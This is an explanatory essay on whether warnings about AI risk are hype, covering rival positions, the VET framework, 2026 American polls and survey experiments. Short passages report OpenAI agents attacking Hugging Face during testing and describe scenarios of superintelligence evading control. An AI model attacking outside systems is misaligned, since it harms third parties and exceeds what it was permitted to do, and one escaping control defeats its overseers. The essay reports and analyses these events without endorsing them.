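# AI risk as hype or real danger: public belief, motivated skepticism and how to tell limits from interested claims

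## What is disputed when AI risk is called hype

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, by accident, through deliberate misuse, or because people lose control of them. Debate about it spread widely after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the debate concerns large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible global catastrophe. Some researchers, including people who run or work at those companies, believe that future AI systems pose such a risk, and other people call that belief hype.

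Each side also accuses the other of ulterior motives. People who call AI risk hype say that those who warn about it are advertising AI, since a product that could end the world must be impressive. Those who warn reply that the skeptics are telling people what they want to hear, or that they want to shield profits from regulation.

The word "hype" confuses the dispute because it can refer to three different claims. Someone who calls AI hype may mean that the systems are weak and cannot do what their makers promise, that the danger is small whatever the systems can do, or that the person raising the alarm does not believe it. Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. For example, a failed test may show that a system is weak, but no test can show that an executive does not believe their own warning, and the system could be dangerous even if they don't.

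The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, keeps these questions apart. As a skeptic, he compares attending a conference on AI threats to sitting through a service of somebody else's religion, and he thinks there is only flimsy evidence that AI is heading for superhuman ability. He thinks the people he meets there are wrong but sincere. He describes them as well-meaning experts and rejects the idea that the field is full of frauds.

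A capability claim is about what an AI system can or cannot do, and a danger claim is about how much harm AI does or could do. Hype is a claim that overstates AI's power, benefit or danger relative to the evidence, and dismissal is a claim that understates its power or danger relative to the evidence. Both warnings and sales pitches can therefore be hype, and the same speaker can overstate what a product does while understating the harm it might do.

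Claims that AI is dangerous often rest on claims about what it can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at nearly all tasks) would transform society as prior to the question of whether the change would help or harm. Settling capability first makes sense for extinction, which a weak system could hardly cause, but not for smaller harms, because people can be hurt by trusting a machine that does not work.

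### Four combinations of capability and danger

Crossing the two kinds of claim gives four positions: AI is strong and dangerous, strong and safe, weak and harmful, or weak and harmless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the starkest version of the view that AI is "strong and dangerous". He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which puts the chance of doom at nearly 100 percent, according to the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) in *VET*. In her summary, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) would develop its own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and be too complex for anyone to control. The book argues this through thought experiments. A reader can accept every step and still not worry about the models now on sale, because the argument also depends on a separate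 claim about capability, that somebody will build superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, also sees AI as strong and dangerous, but with much less certainty. Morris reports that he has given figures of 10, 20 and even 50 percent for the chance of doom.

The utopian writing of some technology investors belongs under "strong and safe". Morris lists Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) among the narratives in which powerful AI soon brings abundance to everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed a far more careful position that is also closer to this category than to any other, though "safe" describes it only loosely.

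*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Those technologies brought great change, but over decades and under human direction. The paper uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and to recommend treating AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies.

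New technology changes society in stages, each with its own limit on speed. Inventors find new methods, such as LLMs. Developers turn the methods into products, and individuals and firms decide to use them. Use then spreads through society, which may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change laws. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they rebuilt their plants around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours.

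Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are serious, citing a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software supplier Epic. The tool did well in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it flagged in validation were ones doctors had already recognized. The example shows why hospitals should adopt such tools slowly, but it also counts against the claim that they do, because hospitals were already using the tool when the failure was found.

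The same chain is why they are relatively calm about danger. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argued that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many places to intervene, even if AI systems began to improve themselves. They wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it, or making its goals match human values, "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They also told readers not to take them for AI skeptics. They predict slow change even if capabilities advance fast, so a disappointing new model is not evidence for their prediction.

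AI is hardest to call "safe" when it comes to misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares its view of jobs but not of risk. The paper agrees that AI poses risks of misuse and notes that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt. Slow diffusion may therefore protect an accountant's job, but it does not protect a power grid. For misuse, the paper makes a separate argument for resilience, in which governments should help schools, hospitals and utilities find their own security flaws and should improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. It favors these measures over restricting models because, by its estimate, freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months.

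The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that there are speed limits on AI progress, and that control is sufficient without alignment. The main disagreement is whether external limits will still constrain an AI system once it is more capable than the people who maintain those limits. Electrification is good evidence about how fast factories change, but it is no evidence on this question because electricity could not act on its own.

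In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI is weak and harmful. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they say chatbots depend on a parlor trick. People make sense of language by imagining what a speaker had in mind, and they do the same with a chatbot's output, although no mind is there. The harm comes from how institutions use the technology. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly because a studio could hand a writer a machine-made script and pay the rate for a rewrite, which is much lower than the rate for an original. Bender and Hanna expect the poor to get automated medicine, tutoring and legal help while the powerful keep human professionals. They also blame data centers for worsening climate change, and they reject outright the idea of extinction by AI.

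Morris objects that such critics contradict themselves by calling AI ineffective while fearing that it will spread too fast. The objection fails in the writers' case, because a studio can use AI to cut pay even if the script it produces is bad. The script only has to be good enough to count as a draft, which a writer can then be hired to fix. Bender and Hanna make a weaker argument when they dismiss the fear of extinction by tracing it to ideologies that they call eugenicist in origin, since who holds a belief does not determine whether it is true.

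Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, holds a related view. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees announced online that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build superintelligence, because many key innovations are missing and enlarging LLMs will not supply them. The labs expect their models to program better successors, an expectation Newport calls a trope from the 1960s, though an idea's age is not evidence against it. He still fears harm from the attempt, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about damage along the way. As an example, he cites the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out during testing that summer on Hugging Face, a site where developers share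 models. Newport considers AI weaker than advertised, but he also notes that millions of software developers use such agents every day with few problems.

It is hard to find anyone who thinks AI is "weak and harmless". The nearest candidate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has said that LLMs "suck" and who expects human-level AI only after breakthroughs in other lines of research. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of LLMs, reports that LeCun also plays down the risks, but Marcus counts LeCun among the people who have ridiculed him. So the evidence for placing LeCun in this group is partly second-hand, and it covers today's language models rather than AI in general.

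### Newton's two camps and the replies

Few people fall in that last corner, which matters for the best-known attempt to map the field. In December 2024, after a conference in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided the critics of AI into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that outsiders, posting on social networks and in newsletters, hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study the systems hold that it is "real and dangerous". He sided with the builders and researchers and accused the outsiders of taking false comfort in their view.

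People who think AI is "fake and sucks" argue, in Newton's reconstruction, that LLMs predict text without understanding concepts as people do, and that making them bigger brings diminishing returns. They consider these limits permanent, so they conclude that the industry will probably never earn back its investment and that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, if ever. Newton countered with the 300 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in the next year, and a list of uses that included recreating the lost voice of a patient with ALS. As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months.

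User numbers and spending show that people want the product and that investors believe in it, which is some evidence that it is useful. The Amazon figure counts attack attempts but doesn't show how many involved AI. None of these facts is evidence against the view that the product is popular, unreliable and harmful.

Marcus, the only skeptic whom Newton discussed at length, made that reply almost at once. *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* called the division a false dichotomy that assumes a stupid AI cannot be dangerous. Marcus argued that a system that does not track facts is useful for propaganda, and that a system that makes things up is alarming if an army uses it to pick targets. He wrote that AI is real, that LLMs in particular are wildly overrated, and that they are already dangerous. He added that skeptics tend to document risks and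 to criticize people who downplay them. He also drew a policy conclusion that Newton could have accepted, which is that governments should start preparing now if there is a 5 percent chance that he is wrong about diminishing returns.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, explains how a weak product does damage. He distinguishes a technology that works as intended but has unforeseen results at scale from one that institutions come to depend on despite its flaws. His example is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates gunfire for the police. In 2012 the *New York Times* covered the worry that it would work too well and record private conversations. In 2024 the paper reported an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time. Karpf says police departments had spent millions on an unreliable tool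 and harassed people because of its errors. A reporter who asked only whether such surveillance was desirable would have failed to ask whether ShotSpotter worked.

Newton was right, as Karpf grants, that skeptics have kept announcing that AI could not do the next thing and have been slow to admit how fast it improved. Newton also conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and he ended by observing that both camps think AI could go very badly. That observation undermines much of his division between "fake and sucks" and "real and dangerous", because if both camps expect harm, they disagree on a single question, which is how capable AI is. The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. also called the division a false dichotomy, and the researcher Abeba Birhane called it a strawman. Marcus collected their verdicts, along with others that favored him, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes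 Out*.

Benjamin Riley, an educator who writes about AI in schools, answered by counting. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he lists eight groups, and a ninth heading for Marcus, who fits several of them at once:

- cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell, who think that LLMs match patterns well and reason poorly
- linguists and neuroscientists who study how models handle language and doubt that they understand it
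- artists and writers such as Ted Chiang, who fear for human expression
- teachers who fear that pupils will hand their thinking to a machine
- scholars around Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR, who see AI as the latest in a line of oppressive technologies
- "neo-Luddite" commentators such as Ed Zitron, who attack the business model and the treatment of labor
- skeptics of doom, where he puts Narayanan and Kapoor
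- technical writers who explain how the systems work and enjoy their failures

Riley asks whether each group thinks AI is fake or that it sucks. He answers no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, and he says that Newton, when pressed to name skeptics besides Marcus, could offer only neo-Luddite writers. Riley belongs to the movement he describes and is a friend of Marcus, and he warns that his list reflects his own acquaintance and leaves out economists, environmentalists and many others. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label he gave them. Even so, the list is varied enough to show that the skeptics are not a single outside camp. But it sorts people by what they care about, so it doesn't explain how any two of them disagree.

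### The VET framework

Morris proposes placing any statement about AI on three scales, whose initials give the framework its name. Valence is the speaker's attitude toward AI, from very negative to very positive. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks AI works, including how accurate and reliable it is and how it compares with people. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects things to change. It covers technical progress, adoption and impact, which can move at different speeds. For example, AI might find candidate drugs in days while clinical trials still take years.

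Four combinations, she argues, dominate American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"; Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares; Hinton |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna; Marcus |
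| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor; the roboticist Rodney Brooks |

Hype and Doom differ only in whether they expect AI's effects to be good or bad. Bender and Hanna make much the same point about boosters and doomers, whom they see, in KQED's words, as "flip sides of the same coin". Effectiveness and trajectory need to be kept separate because adherents of Normalcy grant that AI works reasonably well and still expect slow change. Morris thinks each of the four views exaggerates something. She challenges Normalcy by citing Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos after the model found large numbers of serious security flaws, and she worries that talk of slow change leaves the public unprepared. The Mythos case supports her on technical progress, but it is less relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument for slow change, which is that firms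 reorganize slowly.

Newport's reply to the Anthropic employees is a good test of the scheme. His valence is split, since he is hostile to two companies but hopeful about AI as such, including the game-playing and protein-folding systems that owe little to LLMs. He is moderate on effectiveness, treating LLM agents as ordinary working tools. On technical trajectory he expects slow progress, with superintelligence many innovations away if it is possible at all, but he expects harm soon, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Normalcy is the closest label, but it fits badly because Morris describes Normalcy as seeing no urgent need for drastic action, and Newport wants outside intervention against the labs. The separate scores are more informative than the label because they show that he disagrees with the Anthropic employees about technical trajectory, which evidence can bear on, and that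 both sides expect the labs to do damage.

The scheme has no separate scale for danger. Valence has to cover expected harm, dislike of technology companies and general politics, so a person who both admires and fears AI has no clear place. Morris also uses "Hype" differently from people who call AI risk hype. She reserves the word for optimism and classes exaggerated warnings as "Doom".

The largest omission is the speaker's own motive, which no scale records, although Valence includes the motives a speaker attributes to the AI. This matters for Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Morris cites essays by both men as examples of Hype, and in her discussion of Doom she names both as signatories of a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may believe that the technology could cure diseases or kill everyone, depending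 on how people handle it. Both messages may also help to sell it, a suspicion related to criti-hype, which is criticism that accepts and so spreads a maker's inflated claims. Morris notes that some signatories may have wanted only to signal that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long time, and that the urgency came from headlines.

The same uncertainty applies to the other side. The researcher Seth Baum uses the term politicized skepticism for doubt voiced to achieve something other than understanding. A lobbyist practising it and a scholar trying to understand the limits of LLMs could publish the same sentence and receive the same three scores. Newport discusses motive directly. He allows that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may have pushed it toward reckless tests, but after talking to people connected with the labs, he has come to think that sincere belief in superintelligence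 explains more of their conduct.

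## What polls and survey experiments show about public belief

Newport's impression is that the people who warn about AI mostly believe what they say, which is also the most common view among Americans. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent thought the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important.

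Sixty-three percent of respondents also saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a "significant" risk, and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

These answers are less exact than the percentages make them look. Landymore describes the 17 percent as almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, while TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) says they believe it almost certainly will. A person can hold the first belief and still think the event improbable. "Moderate" is also vague. Two respondents who both accepted Hinton's lowest estimate for the chance of doom, 10 percent, could reasonably have picked different answers.

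TheBlaze also gives the results by party, using respondents' votes in the 2024 presidential election.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
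| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The Express Tribune reports that 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, slightly less than these rows add up to. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, yet his voters were as likely as Harris's to choose the most extreme answer. The two groups differed somewhat more over whether to pause.

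### Belief in the danger and distrust of the companies

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same survey, 45 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, 29 percent trusted them "not so much", and only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

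Because the same people answered both questions, the totals give a minimum for how many hold both attitudes. If 73 in every 100 people are concerned and 74 have little or no trust, at least 47 must belong to both groups, since 73 and 74 add up to 147. So, sampling error aside, close to half of American adults share a fear that AI executives have voiced and have little or no trust in those executives. The true figure is probably higher. The Politico totals give no such minimum, because 63 percent and 26 percent add up to less than 100. Everyone who called the warnings marketing could have thought the risk small.

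A person can believe that an executive is truly afraid of AI and still distrust him because they expect him to cut corners. Two people in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* criticize AI companies without accusing anyone of faking a warning. A 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey says that many of the companies are trying to do good, but that "profit is their bottom line" and safety could suffer for it. A 41-year-old Republican from Colorado complains that companies build things because they can, without thinking about whether they should.

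In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults about companies' motives for encouraging people to use AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and make tasks easier. Since each motive had majority support, many respondents must have seen both selfish and helpful motives in the same companies. Politico's question, at least as news outlets describe it, made respondents choose between sincerity and marketing, so those who suspected both had no good answer.

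Other pollsters have found similar distrust. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes a poll of 2,257 likely voters that the advocacy group Demand Progress published in December 2025. Only 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress was campaigning against a federal ban on state AI laws, so it had an interest in that result. But a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, had a similar result. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

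The public has no obvious alternative that it trusts more. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and 86 percent in Quinnipiac's wanted companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed them down. Yet two thirds of respondents to the May CBS survey doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few people thought either party was better on the issue.

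The Politico poll doesn't establish that AI leaders persuaded anyone, though Landymore concludes from it that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". A person who thinks careless companies are building a powerful technology has a reason to fear it whether or not executives warn about it. In that case, distrust of the companies would be a cause of the fear, and it would be unsurprising to find the two together.

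### Trends since 2023 and opinion abroad

Americans held both attitudes well before September 2026. In August 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that wants policymakers to intervene, published a YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023) reported that 83 percent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 72 percent wanted to slow its development and use. Most did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, wording close to the statement Altman and Amodei had signed that spring. Respondents can agree with a ready-made sentence without much thought, so the 70 percent figure is weaker evidence of fear than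 it looks.

Polls repeated over several years don't show a steady rise in worry about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. But Quinnipiac's figure on harm in daily life rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

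Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results differ partly because the pollsters gave respondents different answer choices. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and most of its respondents in 2025 said so. Quinnipiac reports harm, good and no opinion, so people with mixed feelings had to lean one way or decline to answer. The levels therefore can't be compared between the two pollsters, although each pollster's trend can still be compared. Gallup's decline also ended before most of Quinnipiac's increase, so both trends may be real.

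Worry about AI rose while more people were using it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who used AI tools for research rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33 to 27 percent. The share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 percent. Unfamiliarity therefore can't fully explain the worry.

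Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew found that a median of 34 percent of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The United States was near the top at 50 percent, and South Korea was lowest at 16 percent. The question doesn't directly measure how many people abroad fear extinction, but the results are a good reason not to treat American figures as world opinion.

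### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Between mid-September and early October 2026, four American polls included a question on the pace of AI development. Each offered a different choice.

| Poll | Reported by | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | The Express Tribune | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
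| Reuters/Ipsos | The Straits Times | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Los Angeles Times | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

A journalist could use this table to report either that about half the country wants a halt to AI development or that fewer than a third does. Support for a halt is 48 percent in the poll where the main alternative was to carry on, and 30 percent in the poll where people could choose to slow down instead. The samples and dates also differ, but the extra options are the most likely cause. In the same week as the Politico poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Whatever the wording, more people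 want AI development to go slower than want it to continue at its present speed or faster.

Politico's option for a pause also combined the opinion that AI is already good enough with a proposal for a pause to reduce risks. Someone who agrees with Bender and Hanna that AI works badly, and who would be glad to see development stop, would have to agree that AI is good enough in order to choose that option.

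Many respondents hold their opinions weakly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 percent thought it was positive, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. When Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in their daily lives, only 13 percent offered no opinion. There probably aren't that many more people with a settled view of AI's effect on their own lives than of its effect on society. Some probably chose an answer because the interviewer wanted one.

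The Politico results are another sign of this. Overall, 22 percent of respondents didn't know whether to pause AI development, compared with 16 percent of Trump voters and 13 percent of Harris voters. The rest of the sample, which includes people who didn't vote, must have been considerably less sure than either group, and their opinions could shift quickly.

### Timing and priority

Politico's pollster began polling the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and within about a week of an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The results of these polls may reflect a brief panic.

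Questions that pollsters had asked before give little support to that suspicion. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which could be chance if the two samples were of similar size. General opinion of AI therefore hardly changed. Fear of extinction may have changed more, because the news was about extinction, but the September reports of the Politico and Quinnipiac polls give no earlier figures for comparison.

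Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank it among their top political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought it likely and included AI.

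Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks that voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, the belief is real and could become politically powerful after a crisis. Another possibility is that many respondents never believed it in the way they believe everyday facts, and ticked "likely" because it was one of the options.

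Resignation could produce the same gap. The Los Angeles Times, reporting on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said he could do nothing to control how AI develops. A person who feels that way might well expect a catastrophe and still vote based on the price of groceries. The Argument's survey can't separate these explanations, and it took place before the summer's incidents, so AI may rank higher now.

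Some later polls found majority support for limits on AI, but they don't show that AI will decide votes. In a September Quinnipiac survey, nearly three quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favors stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the choice as one between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who is "more go, go, go". Voters seldom face that choice because candidates differ on dozens of issues, and a question that mentions only AI doesn't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with the others. The same caution applies to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which reported on 30 October, just before the midterm elections, that over half of American voters in a study opposed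 companies building superintelligent AI.

Some of the fear may be dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the Politico result as a reminder of how deeply negative opinion about AI has become, and warns against using majority opinion as a guide to the real risk. A respondent who is angry about job losses or a local data center can express that anger by choosing the most alarming answer. If many did, the 63 percent figure would overstate how many people have thought about extinction and believe in it. Either way, the figure is evidence about public opinion and doesn't help settle whether Yudkowsky or Narayanan is right about AI.

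### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI warnings often claim that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The journal *Nature* took this position in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that technology executives want the distraction, because a law against a future superintelligence would cost them less than a law against what their products do now. Whatever the executives' motives, researchers can test whether hearing the warnings distracts people from present harm.

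*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, reports three online survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they could not choose a favorable analysis afterward.

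Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, another group headlines about its immediate effects on society, and another headlines about its potential benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about catastrophe should have cared less about bias or misinformation than those who had not.

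The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The increase in worry about catastrophic risks shows that participants took in the headlines, so inattention doesn't explain why their worry about immediate harms didn't fall.

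The 2026 polls fit this finding. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, even though 73 percent had some concern about human survival. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. By the same arithmetic as for trust, at least 6 in 10 must have wanted both. The polls show that a large part of the public holds the two worries together, but the experiments are better evidence because polls taken at one moment can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

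Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of reading a few headlines within a survey, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Many participants had probably already seen warnings of extinction during the debate that followed ChatGPT, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure. They could have missed any distraction those warnings had already caused.

These experiments don't test another version of the distraction claim, which is that extinction risk could crowd out present harms in institutions even while the public worries a lot about both. A legislature has a limited number of days in session, a newspaper has a limited front page, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on research into biased hiring software. Testing this version would require records of hearings, articles and grants. Hoes and Gilardi have shown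 that the usual form of the claim, which is about how headlines affect readers, is probably wrong.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

If the public distrusts AI executives, a warning might be less convincing when it comes from one of them. The closest thing to a test of this is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held to find a persuasive case for regulation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them.

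In its July script, Engagious told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

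This is weak evidence that executives make poor messengers. Engagious did not assign people at random to one script or the other, and it changed more than the messengers. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Even if the Hugging Face story caused the whole improvement, the test compared an executive's word with an account of an event, so a university scientist might have done no better than Altman in July. Engagious' summary also gives no figures for the size of the effect.

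Another of its findings, which may matter more for policy, is that participants in July supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August report's list of regulations includes federal testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If the July result holds for the wider public, supporters of such laws don't need to convince anybody that AI could cause extinction, and opponents can't defeat the laws merely by showing that executives exaggerate.

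An experiment on messengers would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary who it was attributed to, for instance an AI executive, an employee who had resigned or a scientist with no stake in the industry. Some participants would also learn that the speaker stood to profit. The experiment would measure belief in the danger separately from trust in the speaker, since the polls suggest that people can have one without the other. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for warnings about AI. The Politico poll, in which 26 percent called the warnings marketing, doesn't show whether suspicion of the speaker caused doubt about the danger. Some of those respondents may have doubted the danger because they suspected a sales pitch, while others may already have thought the danger small and looked for a reason why anyone would warn about it.

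## The argument that warnings of danger are marketing

People who tell pollsters that the warnings are marketing are agreeing with an argument that writers on technology have made since before ChatGPT. At its strongest, it has five steps:

1. A system that could kill everyone must be extremely capable, so a listener who accepts the danger claim also accepts a large capability claim.
2. Investors pay for capability, especially when a company has yet to show that it can earn back what it spends. Customers pay for it too, because they fear that competitors will leave them behind.
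3. A company that warns about its own product looks responsible, and so looks like the right owner for a dangerous technology.
4. Warning costs little as long as the harm lies in the future and the company keeps selling.
5. AI companies therefore gain by warning, and they would have a reason to warn even if the danger were small.

Warnings of danger can work as marketing even when the people who give them are sincere. If investors reward founders who talk about the end of the world, sincere believers will raise more money than equally able founders who expect to run an ordinary software business, and the industry will fill up with them. The argument is easier to refute if it relies on deceit, because every honest employee is then evidence against it.

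The argument's first step, that a dangerous system must be powerful, holds only for extinction, since weak systems such as ShotSpotter do harm too. A powerful system can also be hard to sell. A bank would not want to install an AI agent that breaks into other companies' servers, however capable the agent is.

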